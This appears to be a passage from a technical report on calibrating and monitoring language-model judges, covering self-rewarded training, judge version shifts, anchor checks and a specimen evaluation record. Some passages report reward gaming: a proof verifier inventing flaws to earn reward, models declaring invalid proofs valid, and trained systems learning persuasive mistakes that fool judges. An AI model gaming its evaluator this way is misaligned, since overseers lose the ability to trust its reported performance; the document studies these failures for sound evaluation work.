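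One option is to have people label a sample of the model's answers in every round and correct the preference pairs to match. Zhu and colleagues simulated this with GPT-5 in place of people. When they corrected some of the model's wrong self-judgments, the share of good answers reached 95.6%, compared with 92.2% without corrections. Labels from each round also show whether f is rising. Fifty wrong answers per round would be enough to notice a jump like the one in Zhou's experiment, from 0.65 to 0.91. Measuring a change to within five points would take about 700 wrong answers per round.

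Another is to mix in tasks that a program or an answer key can check. In Zhou's control, such a reward raised accuracy without inflating the judge's pass rate. The developer can also compare the judge's verdicts on these tasks with the key as a warning check. But a stable f on arithmetic doesn't guarantee a stable f on essays, where the model can still learn to be persuasive. A right final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and declared them valid.

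In one project, experts scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a model called the verifier learned to predict these scores and list each proof's flaws. The verifier could still get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the flaws. So experts also scored the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores. After the meta-verifier's scores were added to the verifier's reward, the average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. However, the meta-verifier itself gave these quality scores, and the verifier became no better at predicting the experts' scores for proofs.

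The verifier then supplied the reward for a model that writes proofs. As the proofs improved, the verifier needed new training labels, and in the last two rounds a fully automatic procedure produced them. The verifier wrote many reports on each proof, and the meta-verifier checked the flaws they listed. If it confirmed enough of the reports with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof received full marks. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. But if a subtle error appears in none of the reports, the procedure labels a flawed proof as perfect and trains the next verifier on that label.

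Such errors could have made the training less effective, but they couldn't inflate the main results, because experts graded the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition. A final score can be traceable even if the training reward isn't. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems is weaker evidence, because the scores came from DeepSeek's own verifier and only DeepSeek's model, of the three, had trained on that verifier's rewards.

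### What has to stay out of training

For the final score to mean anything, the developer has to keep three things out of training:

- The test questions, including their answers, rubrics and close variants. Lumer and colleagues separated whole topics, because two questions from the same article can share an answer. Even summary statistics can convey something about a test. The loop of Dai and colleagues compared its own tasks with the benchmark's on features such as the number of criteria per task.
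- The reference labels for the final calibration. The developer can't also use them to train the judge, revise its prompt or correct preference pairs.
- The final judge's verdicts, even as a guide to when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep. Yuan and colleagues used Claude 2 to choose a stopping point and GPT-4 for the final comparison.

A judge's error rates can change even when the judge is kept out of training, as the Qwen3-14B judge in Zhou's ensemble experiment demonstrates. The developer therefore needs reference labels on answers from the trained system. Since these answers don't exist until training ends, their labels can't have influenced training. But if the developer uses the labels to choose between two versions, or resumes training after seeing them, they need new labels for the next score.

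## How long a calibration lasts

A calibration describes one judge, with one prompt, on one kind of output, when somebody compared it with the reference. Training a system on the judge's verdicts can make the calibration useless even if the judge doesn't change. If the judge does change, because its provider releases a new version or the evaluator rewrites the prompt, the old calibration doesn't cover its new scores.

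### Repeatable and wrong

A judge is repeatable if it gives the same verdict whenever it scores the same answer. Neither repeatability nor agreement between judges shows that the verdicts match the reference. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

Suppose the reference accepts five of ten answers. Two judges accept any answer longer than 300 words. Six of the answers are that long, and three of those six are right.

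| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First judge, first run | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| First judge, second run | the same 3 | the same 3 |
| Second judge | the same 3 | the same 3 |
| Reference | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Because t and f are both 0.60, J is zero and the verdicts contain no information about which answers are right, even though the first judge is perfectly repeatable and the second always agrees with it.

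Norman and colleagues found a milder case among real judges. When Qwen 3 8B judged the same pairs of answers several times, its test–retest reliability was 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges in that test. But when it judged every pair in both orders, the share of wins for the answer shown first was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with one objectively correct answer each, its chance-corrected agreement with the labels was only 0.29.

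Taking the majority of several verdicts from such a judge doesn't help much. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested this in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, using Qwen3-1.7B on a set of adversarial pairs. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one verdict to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the model mostly repeated its mistakes.

For graded scores, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) measures a judge's closeness to human ratings in two ways. The signed bias is the average of the judge's score minus the human's, and the mean absolute error is the average size of that difference, ignoring its sign. A judge that scores half the answers one point too high and the other half one point too low has a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of one.

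Random variation is less of a problem for a calibrated score. If a judge sometimes changes its verdict at random, t − f is smaller, but the judge's verdicts on the calibration set vary in the same way, so the correction accounts for the randomness. The correction fails when t or f changes between calibration and use.

### Gauge studies and their limits

Manufacturers test their instruments with gauge studies, in which several operators measure the same parts several times each. *A Review of Measurement System Uncertainty Handoffs Across the Manufacturing Decision Lifecycle* (2026) gives the usual model:

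reading = overall mean + operator + part + operator–part interaction + repeat error

In a gauge study of model judges, the parts are answers and the operators are judges or prompts. The interaction term covers cases such as a judge that is strict only with short answers.

Suppose scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.3 between repeated runs and 0.4 between judges. Variances add, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Gauge studies call the 0.4 "reproducibility", while the ISO 5725 standards use that term for the combined 0.5 (*Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies*, 2026). Anyone comparing two reports needs to know which definition each one uses.

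The more important limitation is in the model itself. If every judge scores answers one point too high, the extra point becomes part of the overall mean, and adding judges or repeats won't reveal it. Repeats are still necessary, because one run isn't enough to separate random noise from a judge's stable reaction to a particular answer. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason.

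*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts gauge studies to panels of judges. Its method treats the items, the judges and deliberate disturbances, such as swapping the answers or tightening the rubric, as sources of variation, and uses the results to estimate, without labels, which majority votes are likely to be wrong. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a panel of 17 judges chose the wrong answer in 34% of cases. In the half that the method rated safest, the panel was still wrong in 19.5% of cases, compared with 22% to 25% for simpler methods. The method estimates the panel's shared preference, and as Ba and colleagues acknowledge, judges can agree for the same wrong reason.

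Statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for examinations, need even more caution. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdict on every item was known. One popular coefficient, KR-20, measures how consistently the checklist items rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so it gave almost no information about the judge.

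The coefficient depends heavily on how widely the answers vary in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only that spread. Zhu therefore objects to Choi and colleagues treating a reliability below 0.70 as evidence that a model can't serve as a judge.

The error rates were much more informative. They showed that the judge was too lenient, since it accepted 10.4% of the checklist items that an answer lacked and rejected 0.1% of those it contained. Zhu concludes that claims about a judge require either correct labels or deliberately varying the prompt. Repeating the same prompt reveals only random noise, and varying it reveals sensitivity to wording but not accuracy.

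### The same request on another day

Even an identical request may not get the same reply. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) wanted to use a model to rank partial solutions to arithmetic problems. They decided in advance to require 99% agreement when they sent the same requests the next day. They got 78% and had to abandon the original study, although every request had arrived intact and all the recorded details of the model were unchanged.

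In a follow-up, agreement was 0.805 between requests on the same day and 0.800 between requests on different days, so most of the disagreement already appeared within an afternoon. One known cause is that providers process many users' requests together, which can introduce small arithmetic differences that change the output. Four providers had similar problems. The researchers also ran the model on their own server with software designed to prevent these differences, but this helped only when the server had little traffic.

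The judge in this study had to rank ten candidates, some of them almost equally good. An accept-or-reject verdict should be more repeatable. But the study shows that a model's name and recorded settings don't guarantee a fixed instrument.

### Replacing a judge with its next version

In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) examined what happens when an evaluator replaces a judge with its successor and changes nothing else. They had old and new versions from three model families score 348 research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions. For each stage, they fixed the prompts, code and analysis before generating any scores.

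They describe a judge's score as

score = g(w · z + b)

where z stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness, evidence and novelty, w for the weight it gives to each, and b for its general leniency. The function g converts the result to the scoring scale. A new version can change any of these. The scores below are invented to show the effect on four proposals.

| | A | B | C | D | Action |
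|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | |
| New judge, shifted zero point (b) | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Recalibrate |
| New judge, changed order (w) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| New judge, lost resolution (g) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Withhold the new judge |

Subtracting one point corrects the shifted zero point in this example. A changed order is harder to notice because the average is still 4.5. No conversion formula can correct it, since proposals with equal old scores may now deserve different new ones. If all the scores are equal, conversion can't recover any differences between the proposals.

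Zhang and Yang found something close to each of these. Shifts in the table are in standard deviations of the scores. Ordinary proposals are those not among the 48 anchors.

| New version | Shift on anchors | Shift on ordinary proposals | Rank correlation with old version (τ) | Share of top 30% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% |
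| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% |

Qwen's change was mainly a shifted zero point, and it contradicts the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. Gemma's was a changed order, with the new version stricter than the old one on weak proposals (by 0.80) but more lenient on strong ones (by 0.43).

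The new version of Mistral could no longer distinguish between most of the ordinary proposals and gave 93% of them the same score. At most 7% can have scored higher, so tie-breaking chose at least three quarters of any "top 30%". The 59% turnover overstates the effect of the version change, because many proposals also changed places when the same version scored them twice. Only 14 of the 59 percentage points exceeded that run-to-run turnover. Even so, a selection that changes this much between runs is of little use.

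The new Mistral still understood the proposals. It wrote specific comments on each one, and when asked only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in its scores. It still distinguished good from bad on 48 code-review items, so testing it only on code would not have revealed the reduced spread in its proposal scores.

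### Auditing the new version first

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before anyone relies on a new version. This is roughly what it takes for both versions to score 48 anchors twice. The anchors should come from the same field as the real items and include good, flawed and ordinary examples. The evaluator then does the following:

1. Check the resolution. If more than half the scores are the same, or the good and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations, withhold the new judge.
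2. Compare the rankings. If the two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself, rescore the items with the new version or keep the old one.
3. Count the anchors that cross the pass mark. If more than 10% do, recalibrate.

The thresholds are provisional, since Zhang and Yang chose them after seeing much of the data. They then applied the thresholds unchanged to two other replacements, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and from DeepSeek's "flash" model to its "pro" model. Under the audit, both replacements needed recalibration. By the second criterion, the new Qwen would need rescoring too, because its ranking of the ordinary proposals differed from the old one by more than random noise. Recalibration may be enough for a claim about the average score, but it can't restore individual scores. Even when fitted to all the ordinary proposals, a linear conversion removed less than 8%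 of the variation between proposals in the difference between the two versions' scores.

A result on anchors may not hold for ordinary items, as Gemma's shift shows. If a judge becomes stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, its average shift depends on the mix of the two, and the anchors deliberately included many flawed proposals. Anchors can also reveal a shift but understate its size. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors but 0.73 stricter on ordinary proposals, and the share of items on which the versions disagreed about passing rose from 12.5% to 33%. Recalibrating on the anchors reduced the disagreement only to 19%.

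The audit mostly compares the new judge with the old one, which may have been worse. The new Qwen and the new Gemma both distinguished sound anchors from flawed ones much better than their predecessors did. Converting their scores back to the old scale would preserve the old judges' errors. The evaluator should calibrate the new version directly against the reference to make its scores traceable.

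### Did the judge change, or the product?

Companies also use judges to monitor deployed products. If a chatbot's scores start to fall, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. A provider may update a judge without telling anyone. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these causes with an anchor set of 200 answers that people have scored. After every five ordinary items, the current judge rescores one anchor chosen at random. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge.

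Someone who watches this gap continuously will eventually see it look alarming by chance. A common practice is to statistically test the most recent results every time a new one arrives, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. In Li's simulations, this rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

Li instead uses a series of bets against the claim that the judge is unchanged. The stake starts at 1, and each rescored anchor multiplies it by

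1 + λ × (usual gap − new gap)

The gap is the judge's score minus the human score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The size of the bet, λ, may depend only on earlier results. This version is a bet that the judge has become stricter, and reversing the sign gives a bet that it has become more lenient. If the judge hasn't changed, the factor averages 1, so the stake doesn't tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. That limit holds however often people check the evidence and whenever they stop. Five scoring criteria and two directions make ten bets, so the overall risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, though in practice it was 3%.

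If the judge becomes stricter by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap falls by 0.125 after rescaling. With λ = 1, each anchor multiplies the stake by 1.125 on average, and the stake passes 100 after about 40 anchors, or 200 ordinary items.

A separate alarm watches for falling scores on the product itself. Li combines the two as follows, with a waiting period of, for example, 300 items:

| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Conclusion |
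|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change detected |
| Yes | None, or only after the waiting period | The product changed |
| Yes or no | Before the product alarm, or within the waiting period | The judge changed |

The waiting period exists because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm before enough anchors have accumulated. If both the judge and the product change, the rule flags only the judge, since the product's scores are unreliable until someone recalibrates the judge.

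Li tested the method by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through a stream of assistant answers. The method detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items, and never attributed it to the product. The runs used different random streams but the same replacement, so they test only one update. On a second dataset, made up of summaries, the method detected the change in 50 of 60 runs. The new judge was also more lenient, so the replacement could hardly have set off an alarm for falling quality.

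A harder test kept the same model but told it to grade more strictly. With a waiting period of 300 items, Li's rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the assistant answers and in every run on the summaries. The results depend heavily on the number of anchors. With only 50 anchors, and one rescored after every 20 items, the method detected the Gemini replacement in 4 of 60 runs. In another test with this smaller set, which used a simulated shift towards strictness and a short waiting period, the rule wrongly attributed 48 of 60 changes in the judge to the product.

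The method depends on the human labels remaining a valid reference. If people's idea of a helpful answer changes, the old labels no longer represent it, so Li recommends refreshing the anchors periodically. The method also tracks only the average gap, so it could miss a new version that reorders the answers without changing their average. Zhang and Yang's comparison of rankings would be more likely to catch this.

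### Upgrades and ageing judges

A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four sets of judgments. Of 18 steps from one model to the next, only two brought a clear improvement, both from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. None of the nine steps between MiniMax releases did, and their accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 points.

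A calibration for one MiniMax release may not work for the next, even if both are equally accurate as judges. Suppose half the answers being judged are right. A judge that passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones is correct 85% of the time, and so is a judge that passes 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. But switching from the first judge to the second lowers the pass rate from 55% to 45%, and correcting the new pass rate with the old error rates would give an estimated score of 36% instead of the true 50%.

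A judge can also become outdated without changing, as the answers it scores come from newer models. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) used answers from older, weaker models to train judges to pick the correct one of two answers to difficult mathematics problems. When the judges assessed answers from newer, stronger models, accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points across all nine combinations of base model and training method.

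Some of this drop may occur because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. Retraining gives a fairer comparison because the test answers stay the same. Judges trained on the newer models' answers did better on those answers in all nine cases, by up to 7.6 points, and usually lost little on the older ones. Most judges were also less accurate on questions that had not appeared in their training, by as much as 10 points, so an evaluator who estimates t and f on the training questions will probably overrate the judge. Retraining produces a new judge, which needs its own calibration.

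### When to recalibrate

A new judge version should always be recalibrated. The audit of 200 calls can quickly show whether the new version is usable at all, but 48 anchors are far too few to estimate t and f precisely.

A new prompt also needs a new calibration, even if the model is the same. Li's stricter prompt moved average scores by up to 0.15 on the assistant answers and 0.23 on the summaries, while the new Gemini version moved them by no more than about 0.07. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, warns that ordinary confidence intervals leave out the variation due to wording, temperature and choice of judge, and that collecting more data makes them more misleading. Changing the rubric, the sampling settings or the extraction program calls for a new calibration too.

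A new kind of system to evaluate is the easiest trigger for recalibration to miss, because the judge and its anchor scores stay the same. The anchors are old answers, so they can't show that a new model makes more persuasive mistakes or has learned from the judge's verdicts. The evaluator needs reference labels on the new system's own outputs, as in the residual check that Landesberg and Narayan propose.

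Elapsed time is a reason to check the judge because a provider can change a hosted model at any time without changing its name. Norman and colleagues collected all their results within five weeks and describe them as a snapshot for this reason. Elapsed time does not itself cause error, and Zhu and Zhang found a negligible difference between same-day and next-day agreement. No study here supports a standard interval such as three months. A sensible schedule depends on how often the provider updates the model and how much harm an undetected change would do. An evaluator who runs the model's fixed weights on their own machines can check less often.

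These checks need fewer answers with a fixed anchor set than with fresh samples. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and randomly changes its verdict on 10% of wrong answers from one run to the next. Rescoring about 155 wrong anchors would measure a change in f to within five points. Drawing a new sample for each check would require about 490 wrong answers per sample. If the evaluator finds a change, they should recalibrate before reporting another score and recheck any scores produced after the last successful check, because the judge could have changed at any point since then.

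## What a traceable evaluation report would state

To rely on a model-judged score, readers need to know how the evaluator calibrated the judge and what that calibration covers. The record below gives this information for an invented claim: "Self-rewarded training raised the share of acceptable answers by ten points."

### A specimen record

Suppose a developer trains a tax assistant on the assistant's own judgments of its answers. To compare the versions before and after training, the developer gives each a separate random sample of 2,400 user questions. Tax advisers label 400 answers from each version, and a judge model from another company scores all 4,800 answers.

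| Entry | Specimen |
|---|---|
| Measurand | Share of answers to users' tax questions from October 2026 that the panel would accept, before and after training |
| Reference and date | Majority verdict of three tax advisers, who look up the relevant rule as a written procedure requires; labels from 9–13 November 2026 |
| Labellers and agreement | Twelve advisers who did not know which version wrote an answer; pairs agreed on 85% of answers (κ = 0.67) |
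| Judge | Exact model release, with the full prompt, rubric, settings and extraction program attached; all verdicts from 16 November |
| Calibration set, before training | Panel accepted 240 of 400 random answers; judge accepted 216 of these 240 and 32 of the other 160 |
| Calibration set, after training | Panel accepted 280 of 400 random answers; judge accepted 260 of these 280 and 48 of the other 120 |
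| Pass rate on the remaining 2,000 answers | 62% before, 77% after |
| Correction and uncertainty | PPI++ for each version separately: 60% ± 3.7 and 70% ± 3.8, a gain of 10 ± 5.3 points (95% intervals) |
| Relation to the system | Different model family; the judge supplied no training data or reward and did not help choose the checkpoint; test questions and panel labels stayed out of training |
| Last anchor check | 30 November; judge accepted 33 of 155 wrong anchors (31 on 16 November) and 140 of 155 right ones (unchanged) |
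| The record lapses for new scores if | The judge or any part of its setup changes, the assistant receives more training, users ask different kinds of questions, an anchor check fails, or the tax rules change |

The raw pass rate rose by 15 points, which overstates the real gain of about 10. In the calibration set, the judge's rate of accepting wrong answers (f) was 20% for the starting version and 40% for the trained version. The real gain adds only 7 points to the raw pass rate, because it is scaled by the judge's t − f of 0.70 on the starting version, where t is the rate of accepting correct answers. The rise in f adds another 6 points, and a small rise in t adds 2.

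The panel's labels alone would give an estimated gain of 10 ± 6.6 points. Adding the judge narrows the interval to ±5.3, about as much as labelling 216 more answers from each version would.

The record includes the full prompt because the model's name alone doesn't identify the judge. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), which introduces software for stress-testing judges, found that minor changes in formatting or wording could affect them and that no configuration was robust on every test.

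The interval reflects the random choice of questions and answers, but not the variation between training runs. The developer trained only one model, so the record supports a claim about that model, but a claim that self-rewarded training generally helps would need several runs.

### When an entry is missing

Some omissions break the chain, while others only make the result less useful.

| Missing entry | What goes wrong | Claim that remains |
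|---|---|---|
| Measurand or reference | The chain has no end | The judge accepted 15 points more answers |
| Panel labels for the trained version | Nobody knows the judge's error rates on its answers | The starting version scored 60%, and the pass rate later rose by 15 points |
| Panel labels for the starting version | There is no calibrated baseline | The trained version scores 70% ± 3.8 |
| Agreement among labellers | Readers can't tell how repeatable the reference is | A panel of unknown consistency accepted ten points more answers |
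| Judge's version or prompt | Nobody can check or repeat the judge's part | A gain of 10 ± 6.6 points, from panel labels alone |
| Correction or uncertainty | Readers have to calculate it from the counts | The same gain, if the report gives the counts |
| What stayed out of training | The model may have practised on the test | A gain on questions the model may have seen |
| Anchor check | Nothing for this result, because all verdicts came from one run | The same gain, but no basis for converting later scores |

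The developer is probably most tempted to omit the labels for the trained version, since they already have a calibration from before training. Applying the old values of t and f to the new pass rate would give a score of 81% and a gain of 21 points, more than twice the real gain.

The corrected gain would be unbiased even with a related judge if there were panel labels for both versions. Without those labels, readers need to know about the relation to guess how much the raw gain might be inflated.

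When the record expires, the old result is still valid for November 2026, but the developer can no longer use the old calibration to convert new pass rates. The reference in this example also expires, because an answer that was right in November may be wrong under next year's tax rules.

Providers can also withdraw a judge. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) found this a significant operational problem when it tested how language models recommend houses to buyers. NFHA's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organisations signed, therefore asks for documented procedures for replacing a judge. For the specimen, the developer could name a second judge in advance and have it score the same 800 labelled answers.

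### What official guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2, which NIST released as a draft in January 2026, contains voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations, from choosing a benchmark to reporting results. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. The draft also describes automated benchmarks as less effective for subjective tasks, which often require a model judge.

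Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) discusses the practices in more detail. The draft suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Its advice draws on NIST's general guide to uncertainty, Technical Note 1900. It says the variation in a model's replies from run to run adds to the variation in scores from using different questions.

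In the specimen, those two sources give the raw gain of 15 points an uncertainty of ±2.8. Correcting for a third source, the judge's errors, lowers the gain to 10, which is outside that interval. The draft does caution that an analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format. According to Arawjo, proposed guidance from NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute also calls for "error mitigation" for model judges, but the concrete statistical advice so far tends to assume large benchmarks and doesn't cover judges' scores.

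The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further on repeated runs. In a study of 14 models, they ran each task five times because a system that always fails on the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. They also found that grading errors in a benchmark made some agents look overconfident when they were right.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises a companion report on statistics, NIST AI 800-3. The summary distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a system's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all similar questions. Suppose a model always answers the same 50 of 100 questions correctly and gets the rest wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 50%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is 50% give or take about ten points, because another 100 questions might have been easier or harder.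 The specimen's measurand is of the generalized kind.

The report also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models. In their simplest form, these models treat the log-odds of a right answer as the system's ability minus the question's difficulty, with the difficulties drawn at random from a wider population. NIST tried them on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and they often gave narrower intervals than simple averages. But those benchmarks have answer keys, and fitting the same model to a judge's verdicts would make the estimated pass rate more precise without bringing it closer to the true score.

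The International Network's guidance covers judges in more detail. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced a first list of practices and open questions in February, after a meeting in San Diego. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the fuller guidance followed in July.

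In that document, NAAIMES recommends model judges with detailed rubrics for items that a program can't check. Besides validating the verdicts against human judgments, evaluators may use several judges or rubrics, calculate how well they agree, and apply prediction-powered inference. They should keep the judge's logs along with the model version, provider, prompts and settings, and report standard errors or intervals. They should tune prompts and settings on items that don't count toward the final score. An evaluator who followed all this would have material for most of the specimen's entries.

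However, the guidance doesn't tell evaluators to report how the judge is related to the system, whether the human labels cover each system separately, or when the validation expires. Its principle of comparability is also overstated. According to NAAIMES, using the same criteria, rubrics and graders ensures that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in how they were judged. In the specimen, the same judge applied the same rubric to both versions, yet 8 of the 15 points came from changes in the judge's error rates.

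NIST has continued to issue drafts. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that sets out a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the latest draft on 24 November, which is open for comment until 22 February.

### Releasing the data behind a score

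Readers can check a record more thoroughly if it includes the individual answers and verdicts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should normally publish each test item, the conditions of the test, the model's response and its score. Every benchmark run produces these data, but evaluators routinely discard them after calculating the average.

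The paper introduces OpenEval, a repository, to show that a common format is feasible. It contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. The format stores the original question separately from the prompt the model received. It also allows several scores for the same response, so evaluators could store a judge's verdict beside a panel's label.

For the specimen, releasing the 800 labelled answers would let readers recalculate t and f, try another correction, or compare the judge's errors on short and long answers. They could also read the 48 wrong answers that the judge accepted from the trained version. If most of these cited a nonexistent tax rule in a confident tone, the developer would know that the training had taught the model to do this.

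If a release in this format contains only the judge's verdicts, readers can recalculate the pass rate but can't learn anything about the true score. Evaluators also need to say which score is the reference and whether they chose the labelled answers at random.

### How far published chains reach

Many evaluations are never traced to a human reference. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers from 2020 to 2026 on uncertainty in language generation. In 61 of them, an automated method, most often a language model, decided whether answers were correct. Only 14 of those 61 papers validated the method against human judgments.

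Even evaluations that include some human checking often cover only part of the chain. The table applies the specimen's standard to four studies from earlier sections.

| Evaluation | Where the chain ends | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues: competition proofs | Experts, who graded the final proofs | The model's scores on those competitions |
| Shao and colleagues: 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's own verifier | How that verifier scored three companies' models |
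| Lumer and colleagues: research agent | One researcher's labels on a few dozen citations, for one of the judges | OpenAI's judges gave the new prompts a score 0.079 higher |
| Dai and colleagues: medical answers | GPT-5.4, applying criteria that physicians wrote | GPT-5.4 scored the full method 12.3 points above ordinary self-training |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 320 human labels | The judges agree with people about 82% of the time |

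The result in the first row needs no calibration because experts marked the proofs directly. Both rows come from the same paper, so readers have to trace each result separately.

The research agent's traceability chain is weak because 80% agreement on at most 48 citations has an uncertainty of at least 11 points either way. That agreement also doesn't cover the other parts of the agent's score. Calibrating the gain itself would require a larger random sample of whole answers from before and after the prompts changed.

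Dai and colleagues' result is the closest real counterpart to the specimen, because one model filled every role in its own training. Physicians could extend the chain by applying their own criteria to a random sample of answers from both versions.

The traceability chain in the study of epistemic authority does reach human judgments, and its 320 labels are enough to estimate the agreement rate to within about four points. But with 82% agreement, a reported share could still be up to 18 points too high or too low. Counts of each kind of disagreement for each model under test would show how large the error is likely to be.

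### Who could maintain a shared reference

Collecting a new reference for every evaluation is expensive, and a developer who runs its own panel has an interest in the result. A shared reference could help with both problems. Laboratories already buy reference materials from national institutes such as NIST instead of making their own.

NIST's AITE programme, launched in July 2026, has some of the necessary parts. It tests models in a sequestered environment on data their developers can't see, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Organisations can volunteer data or models, and NIST publishes the results. The first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, with more to follow.

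A similar programme could calibrate judges. An institute would hold answers labelled by a panel, run an evaluator's judge on them, and return t and f with their uncertainties but not the answers. NIST could begin with its own judge. Its slides for a webinar on AI agents (NIST, 2026) describe "measurement probes", automated tools that extract each claim an AI system makes and use a model judge to check it against the cited source.

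The institute's calibration would apply to the systems whose answers it holds, but a newly trained model could make different mistakes. The institute would therefore have to collect and label answers from new models, or certify the judge's performance only on a named set of older models.

Evaluators could also obtain a misleadingly low f by submitting repeatedly. Suppose an evaluator submits 20 versions of a prompt, all with a true f of 0.20, and the institute tests each on a separate sample of 200 wrong answers. The best version would typically appear to have an f of about 0.15 by chance. The institute could prevent this by limiting submissions or by retesting the chosen version on new answers.

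No single institute is likely to have the expertise for every reference. NFHA wants NIST to support public evaluation frameworks for housing, lending, healthcare and other areas where mistakes can harm people's rights. It argues that the most important decisions are about what to measure, and that a well-executed evaluation can still miss discrimination if nobody asked for a test of it. It would be sensible for specialists to write the labelling procedure and for a measurement institute to keep the labelled answers and run the judges.

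Accreditation could add another check. In other fields, an accreditation body examines whether a laboratory is competent to carry out particular calibrations. Model judges seem to have no such scheme, and neither the NAAIMES guidance nor ANSI's description of AITE mentions one. For now, readers have to assess an evaluator's calibration themselves.

### Labels cost too much

RAND describes the cost and slowness of expert grading as a constraint on evaluating language models at scale. In the specimen, for example, three advisers judge each of 800 answers, which makes 2,400 judgments. If each takes ten minutes, the panel needs 400 hours.

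The developer can skip some of these judgments without changing the result. If two advisers agree, a third can't change the majority, so the developer needs a third opinion only on the 15% of answers where the first two disagree. This reduces the number of judgments to about 1,720.

Reducing the sample loses more information. With 100 labelled answers from each version instead of 400, the gain would be 10 ± 10 points, so the developer could barely show an improvement. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a routine update. A developer who can't afford any labels can still report the change in the judge's pass rate and call it that.

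This much work is easier to justify when a decision depends on the result. Spending 400 hours on every intermediate checkpoint would make little sense, but a developer could do it once before claiming that a new training method works.

### Published references leak into training

Once labelled answers are public, a developer may train on them, deliberately or not. A model trained on the specimen's labels would usefully learn what tax advisers accept, but a later test on the same questions would no longer measure how it handles new ones.

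Keeping methods, code and data private also makes an evaluation harder for others to scrutinise and build on, as *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh et al., 2026) points out. When a programme is sequestered, readers have to trust the institute's labels.

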